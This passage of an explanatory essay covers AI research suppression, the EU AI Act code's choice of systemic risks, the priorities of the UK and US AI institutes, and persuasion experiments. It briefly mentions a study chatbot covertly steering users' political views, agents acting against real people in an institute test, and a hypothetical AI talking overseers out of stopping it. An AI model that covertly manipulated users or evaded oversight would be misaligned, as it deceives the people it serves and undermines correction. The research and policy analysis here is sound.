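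Such disclaimers are useful because they give employees some freedom to speculate, but they do less for research on present harms. A study of lonely Gemini users, unlike an essay on economic policy for AGI, would need Google's private records and might embarrass the company. The people best placed to do that study are in the team that Google has just moved. If Google published one through the Institute, that would be a good sign that it wants debate about its current products as well as about the future.

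### How to tell suppression from quality control

Companies can have good reasons to reject a paper, since a draft may be wrong, reveal private data or help an attacker. Outsiders also have almost no way to count unpublished research, and people who resign over a rejected paper are likely to think better of it than its reviewers did. Resignations therefore show that staff disagree with management, but not how often good research goes unpublished.

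The rejection rate for unfavourable papers isn't enough either. In an invented example, a company receives 60 papers about AI's benefits and 40 about its harms, and approves 87% of the first group but only 60% of the second. Independent experts then grade every submission as strong or weak, without knowing which the company approved. The table gives two possible results for the papers on harms.

| | Papers on benefits | Papers on harms: quality control | Papers on harms: suppression |
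|---|---|---|---|
| Strong papers approved | 50 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 23 of 35 |
| Weak papers approved | 2 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 5 |
| All papers approved | 52 of 60 (87%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

A company that approves a smaller share of papers on harms than on benefits may be controlling quality or suppressing research. In the first case, it treats papers of equal quality alike, and the gap arises because more of the papers on harms were weak. In the second, it might approve every strong paper on benefits but reject a third of the strong ones on harms. An outsider who saw only the totals couldn't tell which was happening.

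No AI company publishes even the totals. For single cases, the most useful evidence is a set of drafts with dated comments. A reviewer concerned about quality will usually identify an error and let the authors fix it. A reviewer concerned about reputation is more likely to object to the tone, ask for the company's name to be removed, or keep requesting changes after the authors have answered every technical point. Of everything in these disputes, the changes to Google's paper on recommendation systems fit the second pattern best. "Stochastic Parrots" has elements of both, because Google's criticism of the carbon figure was correct but its demand wouldn't have corrected the figure. In the OpenAI case, the four sources give a credible account of the mood in a team, but without a draft to examine, their account is weak evidence about any particular finding.

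A comparison of submissions would also miss the papers that nobody wrote. An employee who has watched a colleague leave over a study of job losses may choose another subject. To catch this, a company could register each project with an outside body when it starts, as OpenAI and MIT did with the main questions of their trial on loneliness. The outside body would later ask what happened to the projects that never led to a paper. Many would have failed for ordinary reasons, such as bad data or a researcher's change of job. If the abandoned projects were mostly about harms, the body could ask the researchers why, in confidence and without their managers present.

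## Which risks the EU code makes companies assess

Google and OpenAI could largely decide which harms their researchers studied. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, limits that freedom for companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe by requiring them to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice explains how they can do this.

Under the final version of July 2025, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The first two drafts also required them to assess discrimination. The removal of that requirement started an argument about what the Act means.

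### How the Act defines systemic risk

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65) uses this term to define a systemic risk. European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces both definitions. A systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
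- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the value chain, for example from one model to the many products that other companies build with it.

Recital 110 gives examples, including major accidents, harm to democratic processes, threats to privacy, and bias and discrimination. A recital is an introductory passage that explains a law. Courts use recitals to interpret the law's articles, but a recital can't override an article. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) write in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that almost all of Recital 110 comes from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for advanced AI. Caroli helped write the Act as a European Parliament staff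 member.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, based on criteria such as how many people and businesses use it.

### Who wrote the code and who signed it

The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write the code. It looked for people without financial interests in the outcome, and gave the experts organisational support and legal advice. Three chairs and six vice-chairs were responsible for the chapter on systemic risk. They included Yoshua Bengio, a chair who also led the International AI Safety Report, and Anka Reuel, a vice-chair who led the study of what companies leave out of their release reports.

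About 1,000 stakeholders took part, including companies, academics, civil society groups and governments, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Participants could comment, but the chairs and vice-chairs decided what to change.

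Companies also had influence because signing is voluntary and the code would have failed if nobody had signed it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the regulator by other means that it complies. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

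### The list in four versions

In the table, "may add" means a company could choose to treat the risk as systemic. "Must consider" means it had to think about the risk but could decide it wasn't systemic.

| Version | Risks always assessed | Discrimination | Other fundamental rights | Democracy | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | 6 | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | May add | Election interference compulsory, as a form of manipulation; otherwise may add | May add |
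| Second draft, December 2024 | 5 | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | Must consider | Election interference compulsory, as a form of manipulation; otherwise must consider | Must consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | 4 | For "potential consideration" | For "potential consideration" | For "potential consideration" | For "potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | 4 | Must consider | Must consider | Must consider, apart from harmful manipulation, which is compulsory | Must consider |

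The European Commission's experts listed the use of AI to automate AI research as a separate risk in the first draft. In the second draft they made it part of loss of human oversight, which reduced the compulsory list from six risks to five. Discrimination was therefore the only subject they removed from the compulsory list altogether. None of the four lists mentions the working conditions of data labellers.

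The experts explained their choices most fully in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They favoured risks whose harms could happen quickly, be hard to reverse or set off other harms. Their practical criteria were that the risk should be recognised in major international frameworks, that a developer should be able to assess it, and that existing work should show that some assessment was possible.

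Discrimination met the practical criteria easily, since researchers had been publishing tests of bias for years. Emotional reliance would have had more trouble meeting them, because OpenAI had not yet published a safety test for it. Criteria like these help keep a code workable, but they also favour harms that somebody has already measured. The third draft dropped the practical criteria and took discrimination off the compulsory list.

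In a note to the second draft, the AI Office questioned whether the list belonged in the code, because systemic risk must mean the same thing for every company, including those that don't sign. It suggested that its own guidelines might be a better place, which would have made a public authority directly responsible for choosing the risks.

The third draft required companies to select for assessment any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, provided it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. This was slightly stronger than critics suggested when they said that assessing risks to rights had become voluntary. However, the drafters' own commentary referred to additional risks that companies "may choose to assess", so a company's lawyer could reasonably have concluded that assessing discrimination was optional.

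### What the final text requires outside the four

In the final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how a company must look for other systemic risks:

1. It compiles a list of risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. The list must be based on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
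2. It takes into account what it knows about its own and similar models, including serious incidents, as well as relevant information from the AI Office and the Act's panel of independent scientists.
3. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
4. It decides which of the risks are systemic.
5. It puts those risks through the same process as the compulsory four. It has to develop scenarios, test the model, estimate the risk, decide whether the risk is acceptable and reduce it if it isn't.

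In the first step, companies "will draw upon" examples in an appendix, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. The examples include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment, democratic processes, economic security and public mental health. The third draft's list didn't mention mental health.

The fourth step could exclude most of these risks. In the appendix, being specific to high-impact capabilities is an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, while increasing as models become more capable is only a "contributing" one.

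Two companies could both say they had followed the code even if only one of them tested whether its chatbot makes some users emotionally dependent. Both would have to consider public mental health when listing possible risks. One could then point out that people also became attached to older, weaker chatbots, decide that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, and stop there. The other could argue that a model that remembers a user's life and speaks in a convincing voice creates a different kind of attachment. It would then have to test for the harm and decide how much of it was acceptable.

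The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the final text as an attempt at compromise, which is fair, because a company must now consider discrimination to keep its commitment but can then set it aside. News of the release could make the requirement sound stronger. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, for instance, mentions risks to fundamental rights as an example of systemic risks, which might lead a reader to think that companies always assess them.

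### The case for a short list

The drafters said that the risks they had moved were serious, but that other laws dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's rules for finished AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Gilbert + Tobin reports a related argument that the companies that build products with a general-purpose model should be responsible for protecting rights, because people can use the model in many ways its developer doesn't know about.

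This argument is attractive in cases such as recruitment. A software company that uses a language model to rank job applicants knows which jobs the ranking covers, who applies and how many people get an interview, but the model's developer knows none of this. Anthis and colleagues similarly thought that researchers could evaluate fairness only within a particular context.

A short list also allows more thorough work. A company that must assess 15 risks might write two pages on each, whereas one that must assess four has time to run difficult experiments. The drafters expected the rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, all working at the frontier of AI. If only these companies' models could help someone make a biological weapon, it makes sense for their special duties to start with that risk.

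### The case for including rights

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, had already complained that the first draft's list favoured theoretical safety risks over harms to rights for which there was evidence (CDT, 2024). The AI company Hugging Face wrote in *EU AI Act* that it had also been concerned about the choice of risks since the first draft, so the dispute was not simply between companies and campaigners.

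In March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states. They said they had never intended assessments of risks to rights and democracy to be voluntary.

The negotiators' main legal argument was that the drafters had confused the question of which models the rules cover with the question of which risks developers must assess. Advanced capabilities help determine which models are covered. Once a model is covered, the negotiators argued, its developer must assess every systemic risk it poses, including those that come from its reach. They also argued that only legislators, not the drafters of a code, could narrow the law in this way.

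The same month, the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others signed *Civil society's urgent warning*, which answered three arguments for the third draft:

- Supporters of the draft said it would make compliance easy, because many companies already had safety frameworks like it. The signatories replied that all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in any meaningful way. Google's and Meta's omitted bias and discrimination.
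- Supporters also said that harms to rights arise in finished products. The signatories replied that they also arise from how a developer trains and adjusts the model.
- On the claim that only risks from advanced capabilities count, the signatories agreed with the legislators.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) examined the laws that were supposed to fill the gap. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. Only public bodies and some private ones must carry out a full assessment of effects on fundamental rights. The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks that it can reduce through design or technical information, but it may be unable to fix a bias in somebody else's model.

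A business that builds on the model also gets limited information. CDT found that the draft required a model's developer to document its measures for detecting bias, but not to share this information with the companies using the model. The recruitment firm could test its own product and find that the model marks down applicants who write in a certain dialect. The firm couldn't retrain the model, and it might not know whether the developer had looked for the problem.

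A shop owner who pastes ten CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best three is even harder to cover. If the Act's recruitment rules apply, they may put the responsibility on the shop owner, who has almost no way to test the chatbot. The company that trained the model could run thousands of these CV comparisons in an afternoon.

CDT wrongly said that the third draft omitted the environment altogether, when the draft included it among the risks for potential consideration. This one mistake doesn't affect the rest of CDT's case.

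Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues saw the change as evidence of pressure from companies. They report that someone at a workshop for civil society groups spoke of reducing requirements so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI innovation. The anonymous remark shows that the argument was circulating, but not that it led to the change. The drafters may simply have believed their reading of the Act, which some of its wording supports.

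### How the arguments fit the wording of the Act

The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" is a problem for the legislators because it is part of the definition of a systemic risk, as well as the test for which models the rules cover. If every risk from a designated model counted, the phrase would have no effect. The negotiators may well have intended something broader, but they approved this text, and a court would start with its wording.

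The drafters' reading has two problems. The definition names fundamental rights, and Recital 110 includes bias and discrimination among its examples of systemic risks. It would be odd for legislators to choose an example that usually fails their own definition. The Commission can also designate a model because its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable ones. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues mention DeepSeek's R1, which was apparently below the training threshold but could have qualified on other grounds, such as its number of users. If a model came under the rules because of its reach, it would be strange to ignore the harms its reach caused.

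Which risks qualify depends on how strictly one reads "specific". On the strictest reading, a risk qualifies only if the most advanced models alone could pose it. Discrimination would not qualify, since a crude CV filter can discriminate too. Neither would cyber offence or manipulation, since people ran phishing campaigns and spread propaganda before there were advanced models. The code includes these two because a capable model could make them much larger or more sophisticated.

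Someone could make a similar case for discrimination. Employers are more likely to let a model screen thousands of applicants if it writes and reasons well. CDT also cites research by Hofmann and others on African-American English, which found that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of the dialect even though they understand it better. This is a good reason to require every company to test for discrimination before deciding whether it is a systemic risk, though it doesn't prove that it always is one.

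The claim that developers can't foresee every use is the weakest part of the drafters' case. Article 55 covers risks from the "use" of a model as well as from its development, and the definition mentions effects that are "reasonably foreseeable", so developers don't have to foresee every use. By 2025 they could easily foresee that employers would use language models to read CVs. The code also requires developers to imagine cyberattack scenarios and test for them, even though they can't predict every attack.

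The Act probably allows the code's final text but doesn't require the compulsory list to be so short. The drafters could have kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" on the list, relying on Recital 110. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding answer.

### Enforcement and company reports

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

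The Commission could use these powers to ask a company why it decided that discrimination wasn't a systemic risk. A company with three pages of plausible reasons would be much harder to challenge than one that had never considered the subject, especially if the Commission accepted the drafters' view. In their statement on the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs urged the Commission to announce that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 staff, since a small team would struggle to examine even the four compulsory risks.

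The drafters relied on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to protect rights. Those rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them, to December 2027 at the latest. It did not propose changing the definition of systemic risk. If discrimination was left off the compulsory list because other rules cover it, that reason is weaker while those rules are delayed.

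Companies' safety frameworks have tended to cover the short list of risks or a shorter one. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, and stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Neither framework included a level of discrimination that would stop a release. Companies sometimes publish a bias score in a system card, but it has little bearing on the decision to release a model unless the company has said what result would be unacceptable.

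Outsiders may never see how a company dealt with the longer list. Under the code, companies give the AI Office their full frameworks and a report on each model. They need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. They can also remove sensitive commercial information. A researcher who wanted to know how many companies had considered mental health, and why they had dismissed it, would have to rely on the companies or the AI Office for the answer.

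The environment is a partial exception. The Act requires developers to document a model's energy consumption for the AI Office, whether or not they treat environmental harm as a systemic risk. The AI Office therefore gets information that most companies withheld from Wan and colleagues, but the Act doesn't require companies to publish it.

### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act places a broader duty on very large online platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. At least once a year, their providers must assess risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental wellbeing. The risks must come from the service's design or use, but they don't have to be specific to advanced capabilities, so a provider can't dismiss discrimination on the ground that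 older technology also caused it.

This law doesn't fit chatbots neatly. An online platform stores information from its users and makes it available to the public, whereas a conversation with ChatGPT is normally private. ChatGPT's search function fits better because it searches the web. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of that function for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold, and the Commission began examining whether to designate it.

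If the Commission designated only ChatGPT's search function, the duty to assess risks would cover a question about election candidates that ChatGPT searched the web to answer. It is much less clear that the duty would cover someone's nightly conversations with ChatGPT about being lonely, since those may involve no search. A broader designation would cover more of the harm, but the Commission would have to explain why a private conversation counts as part of a search engine.

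Even a clear duty may not produce good research. CDT cites an early analysis of the first risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, which found that platforms had concentrated on what users post and paid less attention to their own algorithms and design. For a chatbot, the company's own design is most of what there is to assess. The Act requires providers to publish their assessments and the results of independent audits, though they can remove confidential information. Researchers can therefore see which risks the provider of a designated service chose to discuss, but the AI code doesn't guarantee them that access.

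## What the British and American AI institutes study

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and the United States has none at federal level, but both governments set up institutes to test advanced models and study their dangers. In 2025 both told their institutes to concentrate on security, so some harms to society received less official attention.

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute that November. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

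### Britain drops bias

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Kyle said this matched what the public expected of such an institute, but he gave no evidence for this in the letter.

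His department went further, saying that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*. Sunak's launch promise counts against this, as do the institute's own calls for grant applications on societal risks, described in Meyer (2025), *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. But the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start, and the first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, agents and safeguards, but not bias. Bias seems to have always been part of the institute's remit but never a large part of its work.

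Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the British AI institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with such risks.

Kyle answered that other parts of the department were handling bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. The government offered up to £400,000 when it launched the competition in 2023, whereas the AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The comparison is a little unfair, because regulators also work on discrimination and testing advanced models is expensive. Even so, Birtwistle had good reason to doubt that the work would continue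 elsewhere.

### What the British institute has studied since

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six areas of risk. Four are cyber misuse, dangerous science, crime and AI systems that escape control. The other two concern society more broadly. Human Influence covers persuasion, deception and one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots. Societal Resilience, which was new that year, covers what happens as people and institutions come to depend on AI, including disruption to the labour market.

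That summer, the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* set out four priorities for the resilience team: overreliance on AI in critical systems such as power grids, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. Earlier lists of harms had grouped emotional dependence with trusting wrong answers, but this one listed it separately, a few months before OpenAI published its first safety test for it. The institute also offered grants to outside researchers working on the four subjects.

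The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, included a survey of 2,028 people, over a third of whom said they had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The researchers also looked at a Reddit forum for users of the companion service Character.AI. They report that negative posts rose sharply whenever the service went down, and that some people described symptoms of withdrawal. This was a clever way to study dependence without the company's records. But people also complain when other services, such as email, stop working, and those who post on the forum are probably keener on the service than most users. Comparing the posts with complaints about another kind of service would help show how much of the distress was specific to companion services.

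Since its change of name, the institute has also studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how the wording of a question makes a model more sycophantic, and how much AI speeds up common office tasks. In June 2026 it was recruiting for a Societal Impacts team. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advertisement listed psychological wellbeing and trust in information among the team's subjects.

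The institute's work was therefore broader than the announcement suggested. Meyer's February 2025 report that the institute was no longer watching societal risks turned out to be wrong. The government did do what it said on bias, and no post on the institute's blog between the renaming and late October 2026 has a title about discrimination.

Judging by its blog, the AI Security Institute's attention also seems to have shifted again in 2026. On 8 June it published a post about whether chatbots admit to being AI. None of the 18 posts it published after that, up to 26 October, was mainly about a social effect. Many were about cyberattacks or misbehaving AI agents, including agents that had acted against real people and organisations during one of the institute's own tests. The blog is only a rough guide to the institute's work, because research papers often appear elsewhere, and the institute's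 persuasion researchers were running a follow-up survey in September.

Most of the social subjects that remain on the agenda can be described as security problems. Manipulation could help a hostile state, and a bank that relies on faulty AI could start a financial crisis. A biased CV filter that rejects a job applicant is harder to describe that way. The agenda also favours risks that the most advanced capabilities make worse, and the EU chose its four compulsory risks for a similar reason.

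### How well AI persuades people who are listening

The institute's largest published comparison of AI and human persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2026. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people, who held 18,978 conversations. The institute funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

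In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Ordinary online workers who served as persuaders could win £10, and the other human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

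| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. It narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

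The AI's main advantage seems to be how much information it can produce. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were very poor at noticing inaccurate claims.

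In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence. The canvassers were typing to strangers with copying and pasting disabled, so the result doesn't show that AI would raise more than canvassers working door to door.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the researchers also detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

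The institute releases only 24 of the conversations as examples, along with data computed from the rest. Its policy forbids sharing transcripts because they often contain personal details and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Both reasons are sound, but the policy prevents outsiders from checking most of the conversations, though they can redo the statistics. In this respect the institute is much like the AI companies.

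### How well AI persuades people who came for something else

A company could tell its chatbot to slip in political opinions whenever it had the chance, even when a user had only asked for a recipe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built their own chatbot, using models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and paid people to use it for four weeks so that they would become familiar with it.

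They then randomly divided the users into three groups for another eight weeks. In the first group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

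| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Much of the difference arose because the covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of its users. The researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to the app, but the share still reached only 60%. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open discussion. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose habits gave it few, but they were no more persuaded.

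The tenfold difference probably exaggerates how much more effective open persuasion is in the long run. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, whereas some users had last heard the covert argument weeks earlier. Among users whose conversations offered an opening for the covert argument within a day of the final survey, its effect was about 0.1 standard deviations. The researchers warn against treating that figure as causal, but it is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuasive effects fade. Surveying both groups again six months later would give a fairer comparison.

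Covert persuasion also had a downside for the company. Compared with the control group, users were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and they told it to be restrained. A company that also changed the model's training might do better, and even a one-point shift could decide a close election.

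The two studies don't conflict, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive AI is once a conversation starts, while Velez and colleagues measured how rarely such conversations happen unprompted. The British result is the better guide to the effect of a campaign that texts voters and chooses the subject, provided they reply, and the American result to the effect of a company that secretly biases a general-purpose chatbot. A government that had funded only the British study could easily have overestimated the danger from a biased chatbot.

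Neither team needed a company's records. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the American experiment.

### How far the British institute depends on companies

The institute has no legal power to demand early access to unreleased models and relies on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

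Losing access would harm the institute's work on weapons and cyberattacks much more than its work on society. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon is most useful before release, but emotional dependence can be studied only once people are using the product. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more than test unreleased models. They suggest supporting British companies that check AI systems, and research into ways of tracing what AI agents do. Neither would return the institute to studying bias, although an accredited private firm could test for it if a customer asked.

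### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute, also set up in 2023, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement standards. Outsiders pressed it to study social effects as well as technical ones. The government's AI advisory committee recommended that it address "broader societal concerns", according to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*. In September 2024, participants in the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* made a similar request about how it evaluated models.

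Social researchers could take part through the institute's consortium, which brought together companies, universities and civil society groups. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) uses the consortium as one of two case studies of how such researchers try to influence policy. It concludes that influence depends on building relationships with policymakers and practitioners, and that "translating" findings into simpler language, as officials and funders often advise academics to do, isn't enough. If so, the influence is fragile, because a new administration can replace the officials whom researchers have spent years getting to know.

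President Trump took office in January 2025 and soon revoked his predecessor's order on AI safeguards. In March, WIRED reported that NIST had sent the consortium's members a new agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was now to work with companies on voluntary standards and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for security flaws and malign influence in foreign AI systems, and oppose what the government considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Lutnick didn't mention jobs, discrimination or mental health in his announcement. That autumn a different agency, the Federal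 Trade Commission, asked companies about children's use of companion chatbots.

The following month, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide that companies use to decide which risks to look for. Companies can still study a subject that has been deleted from it, but their employees will find it harder to argue for the budget. A 2024 companion to the guide covers generative AI and lists 12 risks, including false information, harmful bias and environmental impacts. It also warns of "emotional entanglement" with AI systems, which the Action Plan did not tell NIST to remove.

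The American government is still interested in some kinds of bias. An order issued with the plan requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In September 2025 the renamed center tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. This is research on misinformation, though the center doesn't call it that, and it is aimed at a foreign competitor. The center's published priorities don't include testing whether an American model marks down job applicants who write in a particular dialect, which would be a different kind of bias.

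Security was still the main subject in 2026. In July, for example, the two institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

### Does concern about catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many researchers who study discrimination or working conditions believe that fear of an AI catastrophe takes attention away from people whom AI is already harming. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The same year, Lazar and Nelson observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The Edinburgh Futures Institute has made the related argument that no industry ever became safer by narrowing the range of people it consulted.

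*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For example, ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment in AI and the worry about existential risk, so talk of the risk may not have increased hype and investment. Even if it did, people wouldn't necessarily have neglected present harms as a result. The paper also notes that companies have shown plenty of concern about immediate harms that might damage their brands.

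Others reply that the two concerns support each other. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's social and political harms could make other disasters more likely or harder to handle. In research on persuasion, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues worry about election campaigns and scams, but also about a future AI system talking its human overseers out of stopping it, and one experiment provides evidence on all three.

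Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in 2025 in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. Participants in every group were much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones.

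That is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks, but it is little evidence about budgets, which do have to be divided. A researcher who spends an afternoon testing a model's knowledge of viruses can't also spend it testing CV filters for bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, whereas an institute's priorities develop over years of meetings with ministers and companies.

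Fear of catastrophe can also lead ministers to increase an institute's budget. Suppose an institute has 100 researchers, 20 of whom study social harms. If ministers respond to the fear by moving ten of those 20 to bioweapons, that crowds out work on social harms. If they instead hire 50 more people, five of whom study social harms, that work gains staff even though its share falls from 20% to about 17%. Critics who count shares would then disagree with defenders who count people.

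Warnings from the heads of AI companies helped persuade Sunak to create the British institute, and without the institute the persuasion experiments and the survey of emotional use might never have happened. But ministers removed bias from its remit so that it could focus on harms they considered more serious. Several of these, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, are also present harms, so ministers weren't simply choosing future harms over present ones.

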